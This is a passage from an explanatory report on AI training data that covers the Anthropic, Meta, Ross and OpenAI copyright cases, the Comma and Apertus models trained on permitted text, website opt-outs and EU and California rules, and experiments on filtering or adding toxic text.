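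One claim about the downloads remained open because neither side had asked Chhabria to rule on it. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default also uploads pieces of a file to other users. An engineer wrote a script to stop uploads after a download had finished, but it apparently did not stop them during the download. If Meta passed on the authors' books in this way, it may have infringed their separate right to control distribution.

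### Whether a flood of competing books counts as harm

Chhabria illustrated the argument with biographies of Lyndon B. Johnson. Readers would probably still buy Robert Caro's famous one, but a model that can produce endless biographies could take sales from less famous authors, who might then stop writing. Publishers Weekly quotes his warning that AI books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

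Alsup accepted that AI might produce a great many competing works. He compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also creates competition, and held that copyright does not protect authors from competitors who don't copy their work. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

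The judges disagree about what copyright is for. Alsup's view has the advantage of a clear limit, because a new book that takes nothing protected from an old one is normally legal, however well it sells. But Chhabria was asking whether a company should have to pay for the copies it made to build the model that writes the new books, not whether to ban those books. A serious loss of income for authors is a good reason to make the company pay.

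Authors who make this argument will need to show how much of the harm comes from copying their books. Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 to 7,000 a year because of AI novels. If sales would have fallen to 7,500 even with a model trained without unlicensed books, the copying accounts for only 500 of the 3,000 lost sales. When AI companies insist that they can't build a good model without these books, they make it easier to blame the copying for the lost sales.

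### What books add to a model

The court records contain strong opinions about the value of books but no published measurements. Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. It especially valued "good writing" that "an editor would approve of", because its customers wanted Claude to write well.

At Meta, one employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". An expert witness for the company said that books are "long but consistent", which helps a model learn to work with long texts. Web pages are usually shorter and vary more in quality. Still, about two thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

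Judge Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or without any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing. If so, the books saved Anthropic money, and a developer with more money or time might have reached the same quality without them.

Both companies probably know more than they have disclosed about how much the books helped their models. Anthropic tested how its models changed when it used more books, fewer books or different ones. It gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled. Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether the books were worth training on. It went on to use them, which suggests that they were useful but doesn't show by how much. Outsiders can also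 approach the question by studying Comma and Apertus, models trained on permitted text.

These cases concern legal risk and provide almost no evidence about how safely the models behave. Neither judge had to consider whether training on books makes a model more likely to help with a crime or deceive its user. The closest evidence concerns Claude's filters and Meta's extra training to stop Llama from reciting its training data. Both mattered in these cases only because they prevented copying. A company that bought every book in its training set would have a stronger legal position, but its model would not necessarily be safer.

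### The cost of buying, licensing and settling

Meta made a more serious attempt at licensing than Anthropic did. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, and the company negotiated with several major publishers. It then learned that individual authors, not publishers, generally owned the right to license books for AI training. No organization existed to license the authors' rights collectively. Some publishers ignored Meta's approaches, and only one proposed a price.

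In spring 2023, after the issue had reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It abandoned the licensing effort after confirming that LibGen contained most of the works it could have licensed from certain publishers. Meta had faced real obstacles to licensing, but it had little reason to keep working on them once it had decided to use the books for free.

An example with invented numbers shows why the lack of a collective licensing organization matters. Suppose 482,000 books are together worth $500 million to a developer, or about $1,000 each. If finding each owner and agreeing on a contract costs $1,500, no single license is worth pursuing, even if the owner charges nothing. An organization that could license all the books at once might reduce that cost to a few dollars per book, leaving about $1,000 per book for the developer and the owner to divide.

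Buying printed books avoids this problem. The *Order on Fair Use* says only that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of them. If a used book costs $10 and scanning it costs $5, buying and scanning one copy of each of the 482,000 books in the settlement would cost about $7.2 million, roughly 0.5% of what Anthropic paid to settle. Even replacing all seven million pirated files, including duplicates, would cost $105 million.

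Licensing is harder to compare because neither order gives a price that Meta or Anthropic could have paid. Meta's $100 million spread over 482,000 books would come to about $207 each, which authors might well have refused. Licensing would have saved Anthropic money only if it had cost less than about $3,100 per book on average, including negotiations. But a license could also have covered future models, which the settlement did not.

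The settlement doesn't prove that piracy was a bad business decision for Anthropic. The company had millions of pirated books in 2021, about three years before it started buying print copies in bulk, and by the time of Alsup's ruling its annual revenue was more than $1 billion. The payment was more than a year's revenue at that level, but nobody outside the company can say how much of its growth depended on having the books early. For a company choosing now, buying is clearly better because it costs little and Alsup has approved it. A company that uses pirated books can't count on settling for 2% of the maximum damages.

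In a brief filed in the lawsuits against OpenAI on 1 September 2026, the US Justice Department told the court that paid licensing would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Chhabria had already called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology, since companies expecting to earn billions would find a way to pay. Meta estimated its generative AI revenue for 2025 at $2 billion to $3 billion, so a one-time payment of $100 million would have been 3% to 5% of that revenue.

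### The ruling against a rival search tool

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair use defense on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, in an opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026). ROSS Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, had built a legal research search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw.

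ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which were labeled by how well they answered the question. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short editorial summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The trial judge found that ROSS infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

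The appeals court held that ROSS's copying of the headnotes was not fair use because ROSS used them for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with their owner. ROSS's advertisements compared its product with Westlaw, and some law firms switched from Westlaw.

Unlike Claude and Llama, ROSS's tool wrote nothing new and only returned passages from existing court opinions. The appeals court pointed this out, and Alsup had relied on the same difference in 2025 when he declined to follow the trial judge's ruling against ROSS. The Third Circuit's decision also does not bind courts in California or New York, where the main cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are.

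Lawyers still expect others to test the ruling in those cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) argues for the ruling's wider importance from the rights holders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The ruling's reasoning seems most useful to plaintiffs whose customers might use a chatbot instead. Someone who gets the day's news from a chatbot may cancel a newspaper subscription, but few people would ask a chatbot for a summary of *The Herd* instead of reading the novel.

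### The cases against OpenAI

The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. No decision appears to have been reported by early December.

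Stein has evidence that the California judges lacked. Neither of their cases involved a model that gave users substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books. The New York plaintiffs won the order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. If those show frequent copying of news articles, OpenAI cannot rely on the point that helped Anthropic most, which was that its model did not give users substantial parts of the plaintiffs' work.

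The outside briefs disagree about both licensing and piracy. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators, argues that robust markets for AI training licenses already exist and that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. He also wants the court to consider OpenAI's "unsavory sources" only as part of the market effect, not as a separate use. If Stein agrees, OpenAI could defend the downloads and the training together. If Stein follows Alsup instead, OpenAI could win on training and still owe damages for how it obtained the books.

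The Justice Department called the market-flooding argument "deeply flawed" in its brief, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). The department's view does not bind Stein, but if he accepts it, the plaintiffs will lose the argument that Chhabria considered their best.

The amounts at stake could be much larger than in Anthropic's case. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion. That total could be far lower, because US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a court might count each newspaper issue, rather than each article, as a work.

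## Comma and Apertus, models trained on permitted text

While Anthropic and Meta were defending their use of books they had copied without permission, two research teams trained language models only on text whose owners had, in some sense, allowed it. Their results help show how much capability a company loses by leaving out all other text, a question the court records leave open.

The two teams defined permission differently. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the nonprofit EleutherAI and other institutions trained Comma on openly licensed text and works out of copyright. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained Apertus mostly on ordinary web pages, leaving out sites that refuse AI crawlers. A blog whose owner has never chosen a license or refused crawlers is therefore excluded under Comma's rule but allowed under Apertus's.

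Apertus's rule is sometimes stricter than Comma's. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, publishes its users' posts under an open license but blocks AI crawlers. Comma was trained on those posts, while Apertus's rule excludes them.

### What counts as openly licensed

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection, the Common Pile, made only of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed for any purpose. This standard excluded text under the popular Creative Commons licenses that forbid commercial use or altered versions. The collection draws on 30 sources, including research papers, US patents, court decisions, books published before 1929, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

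People sometimes repost copyrighted work under open licenses that they have no right to grant, which the researchers call license laundering. They left out sources where they doubted that the copyright holder had chosen the license. For general web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons marks. Such a mark may apply only to one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those whose license covered all their content. They also excluded text written by other language models, because those models had been trained on unlicensed material.

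An open license is not quite the same as agreement to AI training. Someone who released a recipe in 2010 for anyone to reuse was probably not thinking of language models, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. Many of these licenses also require crediting the author, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the texts behind it.

### Seven datasets, one small model

To compare their data with other datasets, the researchers trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model seven times, each time on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. Three of the other datasets were also meant to contain only permitted text, and the remaining three, the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb, were not.

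The model trained on the Common Pile scored higher than the models trained on the other three permitted datasets on every test. Its results against models trained on unlicensed text were mixed. FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection, produced the best model on most tests. The Common Pile model scored highest on MMLU and ARC, which ask academic and school science questions, but did clearly worse than all three models trained on unlicensed text on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday common sense.

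The pattern makes sense given what is in the collection. Earlier research found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on training text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. Such pages rarely carry open licenses, while scientific and government documents often do. A developer that wanted to stay within permitted text could therefore spend its licensing budget on informal writing instead of more academic papers.

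This comparison is the study's best evidence of how much the license rule reduces performance, because the models differed only in their data. But 28 billion tokens is very little by current standards, and the tests did not cover coding, although much of the Common Pile training data was code.

### Comma against Llama 1 and 2

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's Llama 1, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on coding and academic knowledge but fell behind on HellaSwag and PIQA. The second was competitive with Llama 2 and two other models trained on unlicensed text.

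Those comparison models came out in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose older models because newer ones of that size train on far more text. For reference, they also tested Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, and it beat Comma on most tests.

Some of Comma's advantage over older models may also come from newer filters and training methods, which Meta did not have when it made Llama 1. The comparison with FineWeb avoids this problem, and there, training on the unlicensed data usually gave better results.

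The larger obstacle is quantity. For the trillion-token run, the researchers planned to repeat each source no more than six times. For the two-trillion run, they went through the same mixture about twice, so the model saw some sources up to 16 times. A 5-billion-token source repeated 16 times adds 80 billion tokens to the training total but only 5 billion tokens of distinct text. Repetition gives diminishing returns, so a company could not use this collection to train a model on 36 trillion tokens. Comma shows that openly licensed text is good enough to train a capable small model, but not whether there is enough of it to train a leading one.

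### How Apertus applied new refusals to old pages

The Apertus team had much more text to choose from. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data was not in English.

Web archives such as Common Crawl obey a site's robots.txt file on the day they collect a page. If a newspaper began to block AI crawlers in 2023, its articles from 2016 are still in the archive, and most developers would go on using them. The Apertus team instead applied current refusals to old pages:

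1. They ranked websites by how much text each supplied to two large web datasets, and took the top million English and the top million non-English sites.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. They looked for rules against AI crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot.
4. They removed the blocked content from all crawls made between 2013 and 2024.

This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. If the team could not get a site's file, it assumed permission and kept the site's pages. That included sites that had gone offline, whose owners had no way to object.

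The team also limited the smaller datasets it used in post-training to those whose licenses allowed redistribution and commercial use. To measure the effect, the researchers post-trained an early 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus on a public collection of instructions, with and without the license filter. With the filter, the average of their 13 scores fell from 46.6% to 43.5%, a relative loss of nearly 7%. They report an average loss of 5.8%, but that figure matches the change on only one of the scores, a test of social bias.

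Almost all of that loss came from MMLU, which the researchers scored in two ways. One score fell from 53.8% to 39.1%, and the stricter one from 51.3% to 25.3%. The other 11 scores had the same average before and after, with small gains in mathematics and small losses in recognizing toxic text. Since the stricter score fell further, part of the problem may be that the model no longer gave answers in the expected format. If so, a small amount of new, properly licensed training data might fix that.

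### How capable and safe Apertus was

The table compares the finished 70-billion-parameter Apertus chat model with three others. OLMo 2, like Apertus, comes with its training data and code, while Meta and Alibaba released Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 without their training data. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the last two rows.

| | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
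|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Regional and cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Harmful replies to direct requests | 10.3 | 9.7 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| Harmful replies to known jailbreaks | 36.2 | 25.1 | 41.6 | 10.1 |

Apertus did best on regional and cultural questions, where it led the fully open models, but it was well behind in coding and mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had extra reinforcement learning for those skills. The 70-billion-parameter model also improved on the 8-billion-parameter version by less than usual, and they suspect they set its learning rate too low. The gap between Apertus and models such as Llama and Qwen is therefore weak evidence of how much respecting robots.txt reduces capability.

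The safety results are also hard to attribute to training on permitted text. Apertus refused direct harmful requests more often than Llama or Qwen, but known jailbreaks worked on it more than a third of the time. The team chose not to train it to resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. They left defending against jailbreaks to whoever runs the model for the public.

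Results in different languages were more encouraging. On a safety test in 12 languages, the 70-billion-parameter model scored from 38 in Vietnamese to 44 in Korean for crime-related requests, where lower is safer, and 39 in English. English had the worst score on fairness questions. This is far from the earlier gap between English and Zulu in GPT-4, although the test covered only a few of the languages in Apertus's training data.

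To keep Apertus from reciting its training text, the team also used a method called Goldfish loss, in which the model reads every token but is never trained to predict about 2% of them. These gaps make it harder for the model to recite a whole passage. To test the method, the researchers planted 10,672 passages from old books in the training data, some of them up to 128 times. The model could closely recite only 22 of them, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Those texts also appear all over the web with different line breaks, so the method skipped different words in different copies.

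### Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the model can understand images and audio and is better at reasoning, following instructions and using tools. In the same source, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi, an outside expert at the company Artificialy, estimated that the first version of Apertus was very far from competitive when it came out, about two years behind the best US models. He said that closing the gap would take more training, computing capacity and money. Binaghi, also of Artificialy, thought that relying on verifiable public data could slightly reduce quality. If both are right, data policy explains only a small part of the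 two-year gap.

The Apertus team has also published the summary of training content that EU law requires. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab gave the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, but only 48 for the clarity of its general information.

### The data compliance gap

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of respecting opt-outs, because Apertus has no twin trained on the removed pages. Several members of the same team trained such twins on a smaller scale. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the difference between them the data compliance gap. For a given test,

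gap = score with opted-out sites − score without them

The two models must be otherwise identical. The gap depends on the test, the model's size and the amount of training, so no single figure describes it.

The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Removing sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025 shrank the dataset by 8%. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. If one test, Winogrande, is excluded, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points instead, so the difference is close to zero either way.

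They then removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole industry refusing. This took out another 4% of the tokens, and the average score was 42.6%. The model did no worse even on questions about recent events and politics.

The gap is near zero partly because removing a website from the dataset does not remove copies of its text found elsewhere. The researchers looked for runs of 50 tokens that also appeared in New York Times articles. Such runs occurred in 0.354% of documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* found a similar problem with images stored on other companies' servers. The near-zero gap is good news for developers, but the opt-out does not give publishers what they asked for.

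The two models did differ on some narrower questions. The one trained without opted-out sites was weaker on facts from tables and lists, and at spotting subtly falsified statements. The researchers suggest that science, medical and news sites had helped the other model with these.

### How strong the evidence on medicine is

To test the effect of medical sites that had opted out, such as WebMD, Healthline and the research publisher BioMed Central, the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from those sites. The sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, roughly ten times as many as the major news sites the researchers tested in the same way.

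| Added to the permitted text | Biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) | Public health and science claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| Opted-out news sites | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Opted-out medical sites | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| Opted-out mathematics and science sites | 61.6% | 45.6% |

The medical pages produced the largest gain in both columns, which is plausible because few hobby sites republish medical journals. But the gains are small. The PubMedQA scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests the test has 500 questions, so a 1.6-point improvement would be eight more correct answers. In a shorter run, adding the same sites did not improve the PubMedQA score. The second column is better evidence, though even there the mathematics and science pages produced a gain almost half as large.

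Fan and colleagues have good evidence that these small models lose little general knowledge when developers respect opt-outs, and weaker evidence that they lose some medical knowledge. Medical publishers are a fairly small group, so if 10 billion tokens hold most of the missing value, a developer could pay to license those and leave out the other opted-out sites.

### Larger models and later refusals

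A 1.5-billion-parameter model may be too small to show the effect of leaving out training data. Both models in the main comparison scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. If neither has learned much chemistry, removing a chemistry site from the training data will hardly affect their scores. Fan and colleagues make the same point, and add that larger models memorize more and that their tests could not measure scientific reasoning.

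It is hard to predict whether the gap would grow or shrink in a larger model. A larger model can remember more rare facts, so it could lose more of them when the only site that explains them opts out. But larger models usually also train on more text, which makes them more likely to see the same facts elsewhere. Apertus 70B took about 7,500 times as much computation as each model in the main comparison, so repeating the experiment at that scale would be very expensive. A university with a supercomputer could train a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, and any leading AI company could easily afford to.

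The results may also be out of date, because the experiment used refusals from January 2025 and more sites may have refused since. The test without news publishers suggests that losing one more industry would not matter much, but that result depended on copies of the news on other sites. If those sites began to refuse too, the copies would also be lost, and the gap could grow quickly.

### Who sets the opt-out

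Web companies' default settings produce some opt-outs, so a rise in opt-outs would not necessarily mean that more site owners object. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) collected robots.txt files and similar signals from 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites refusing AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda then compared the files with the templates web companies give their customers and found that default settings had produced between 15% and 78% of the refusals, depending on the country.

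| Company | What the owner has to do to refuse | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech online shops) | Nothing | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare | Switch it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Switch it on | 0.2% |

The Czech figure is high mainly because of Shoptet. In August or September 2026, the company added a line to its shops' files that allows search but disallows AI training, and merchants who don't want it have to change the setting. Without that line, the share of Czech sites that refuse AI training would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%.

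As with Anthropic's pop-up, a default setting is weak evidence of what people want. Shoptet's figure therefore does not show that most of its shopkeepers object to AI training. Nor does the fact that 99.8% of Squarespace sites have not refused show that nearly all their owners are happy for companies to train on their pages. The Apertus project treats this lack of refusal as permission to train on a site.

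Refusals can also be narrower than they look. Between 20% and 42% of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name named only one company's crawlers. A site that blocks only OpenAI may object to that company but not to a Swiss university using its text.

Owners who write their own rules probably account for more of the valuable text than these percentages suggest. Sites on a list of the world's most popular opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others in the same country. Lawenda also cites a 2024 audit in which 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most training text had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. A large publisher that opts out can remove decades of articles, whereas a shop's default setting mostly removes product descriptions. Even those may matter for a small language, since one company's default could remove a noticeable share of the available Slovak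 text.

Many studies can also undercount refusals because they take their list of websites from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of 10,000 addresses from the Slovak registry, Lawenda found that 4.3% of reachable sites refused, compared with 2.9% on the list from Common Crawl. That list therefore misses about a third of the refusals.

### What Google removed and what it could still use

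Outsiders rarely see how a large company filters its training data, but testimony in a US antitrust case against Google provided one example. In May 2025, according to Bloomberg, the court saw an internal document showing that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out.

Half is far more than the 8% that Apertus lost. But 160 billion tokens is only about 1% of what Apertus trained on, so Google's figure probably describes one collection, not all of Gemini's training data. A high share of refusals would be expected if that collection was rich in news and other professional writing. Still, the figure shows that an average over the whole web can hide very large losses in the sources a company values most.

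The opt-out also did not cover all of Google's AI training. Publishers opt out through Google-Extended, the robots.txt setting for Gemini. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified that this setting did not apply to Google's search division, which could further train a Gemini model on the opted-out pages for use in search. That use includes AI Overviews, the written answers shown above Google's search results. To refuse it as well, a publisher had to block Google's search crawler and give up its place in the search results.

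Few publishers can afford that. An AI Overview may also hurt them more than a chatbot does, since it appears just when a reader might have clicked on their link. The arrangement let Google respect refusals while losing less capability, because a page that was off limits for one product remained available for another. Competitors without a search engine do not have that option.

### What Europe and California require

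In the United States, whether a company may train on a page despite the owner's refusal depends largely on fair use. In the EU, the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting such reservations.

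The EU's code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, explains how to do so. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, to respect other widely used machine-readable signals, not to bypass paywalls, and to avoid sites known for persistent piracy. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code states that following it does not by itself amount to compliance with EU copyright law. The robots.txt promise covers how crawlers behave when they visit a site, so it does not clearly require what Apertus did with old pages.

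| | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories must respect robots.txt and other recognized opt-outs when they crawl | Voluntary, in effect since August 2025 |
| EU training-data summary | Developers must describe their sources and list the websites that supplied the most text | Mandatory, enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
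| California's AB 2013 | Developers must post a general description of their training datasets | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

Several basic questions about European opt-outs are still unsettled. In December 2025 the European Commission asked for views on which opt-out signals developers should have to recognize, but according to Lawenda it had not published a list by October 2026. Courts disagree about whether a rights holder can opt out with a sentence in a site's terms of service or must use a file that software can read. It is also unclear whether a platform's default setting counts as the rights holder's own decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a hearing in September 2026 in a case about a dataset for AI training, and the EU's Court of Justice is considering whether the 2019 exception covers training a language model. Neither court had ruled by October.

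The training-data summary helps publishers check on developers. Large companies must list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of content, and smaller ones must list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is less. They must also describe how they respected opt-outs. A major newspaper can therefore check whether it is listed, but a local paper outside the top 10% can't tell from the list whether the company used its articles.

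California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers have to disclose where their training data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, whether it was bought or licensed, and when it was collected. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets, but the law took effect on schedule.

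AB 2013 does not give anyone a right to refuse, and developers do not have to list individual websites. A Californian publisher may learn from one of these descriptions that a company trained on copyrighted web pages, but not whether the publisher's pages were among them.

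## Experiments on leaving out toxic and hazardous text

Companies also leave out text they could lawfully use, because they think it would make a model less safe. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information among the web data the company filters out. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds child sexual abuse material. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, OpenAI also removed harmful text "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

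Anthropic discloses less. In its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, it says it removes illegal content through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" but does not name any categories. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it mentions only "deduplication and classification" and does not explain what the classifiers detect.

None of these documents reports how much text was removed or how that affected the finished model. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) complained that some companies write in their EU summaries that they "may use" a filter, so readers can't tell whether they did. OpenAI uses similar wording for GPT-6 Astra, whose screening for illegal content "may include" automated filtering. Stella Biderman, a researcher at EleutherAI, told Fortune that large companies could easily afford to filter out hazardous knowledge, "and who knows if they do it". The public evidence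 therefore comes mostly from experiments on fairly small models.

### Excluding a site or filtering its pages

A company can exclude a whole site using only its address, as OpenAI does with sites that aggregate personal information. But this also removes the site's harmless pages, and it misses copies of harmful pages on other sites. Copies of many news articles stayed in the data in this way when Fan and colleagues removed opted-out sites.

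A filter that checks each document can catch copies wherever they appear, but it makes mistakes. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents in a collection of a billion is hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The filter removes 950,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, so 91% of what it removes is harmless. Losing the harmless documents matters a great deal if they include most of the textbooks on infectious disease, but it may not matter if they are a random 1% of the web.

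### Adding 4chan to a small model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested what happens when developers add toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a web collection that its makers had filtered to remove toxic text. They mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as they added 4chan posts. They trained each version twice.

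To test how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers gave them 8,960 passages that people had labeled toxic or harmless. They recorded the internal values of each attention head, a component that carries information between words, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of passage apart using only those values. A more accurate classifier means the head distinguishes them more clearly. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy, which is useful because developers can control a model best through such heads.

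The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. They used steering, which shifts the values in 30 of the most accurate heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 using a set of prompts called ToxiGen, and loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

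| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, but the 4chan model was always less toxic than the C4 model when both received the same correction. This was also true on a second set of prompts, from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), where DPO lowered the toxicity score to 13.0 for the 4chan model but only to 29.7 for the C4 model.

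Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest score in the table but made it worse at predicting text. Its perplexity rose from about 14 to about 25 (e^3.23). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Weak steering left perplexity at about 14 and still reduced toxicity on ToxiGen by two thirds, so it is the more useful result.

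Before steering, models trained with moderate amounts of 4chan text also scored higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Li and colleagues measured the steered models' capability only by loss, which doesn't show whether those models could still answer MMLU questions.

When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, although it stayed below that of the C4 model. The researchers warn that the best share will differ for other models. Their model was tiny and trained on less than 0.2% as much text as Apertus.

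The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts, which could easily be chance.

### Why exposure can help developers suppress a behavior

A model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal values. It usually has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

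E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so the overlap is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line.

If a model has seen little abuse, and most of it mentioned religion, its direction for toxicity might have an overlap of 0.8 with its direction for religion. Steering the model's internal values 10 units away from toxicity would then also move them 8 units away from religion, and the model might write worse about ordinary religious subjects. With an overlap of 0.3, the same steering would move them only 3 units away from religion. More varied examples of abuse could help the model separate the two concepts, which would let developers steer harder without increasing the side effects.

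The researchers tested this idea on a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data became more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples of them. The researchers did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B. Their evidence for this explanation in that model is the clearer separation between toxic and harmless passages.

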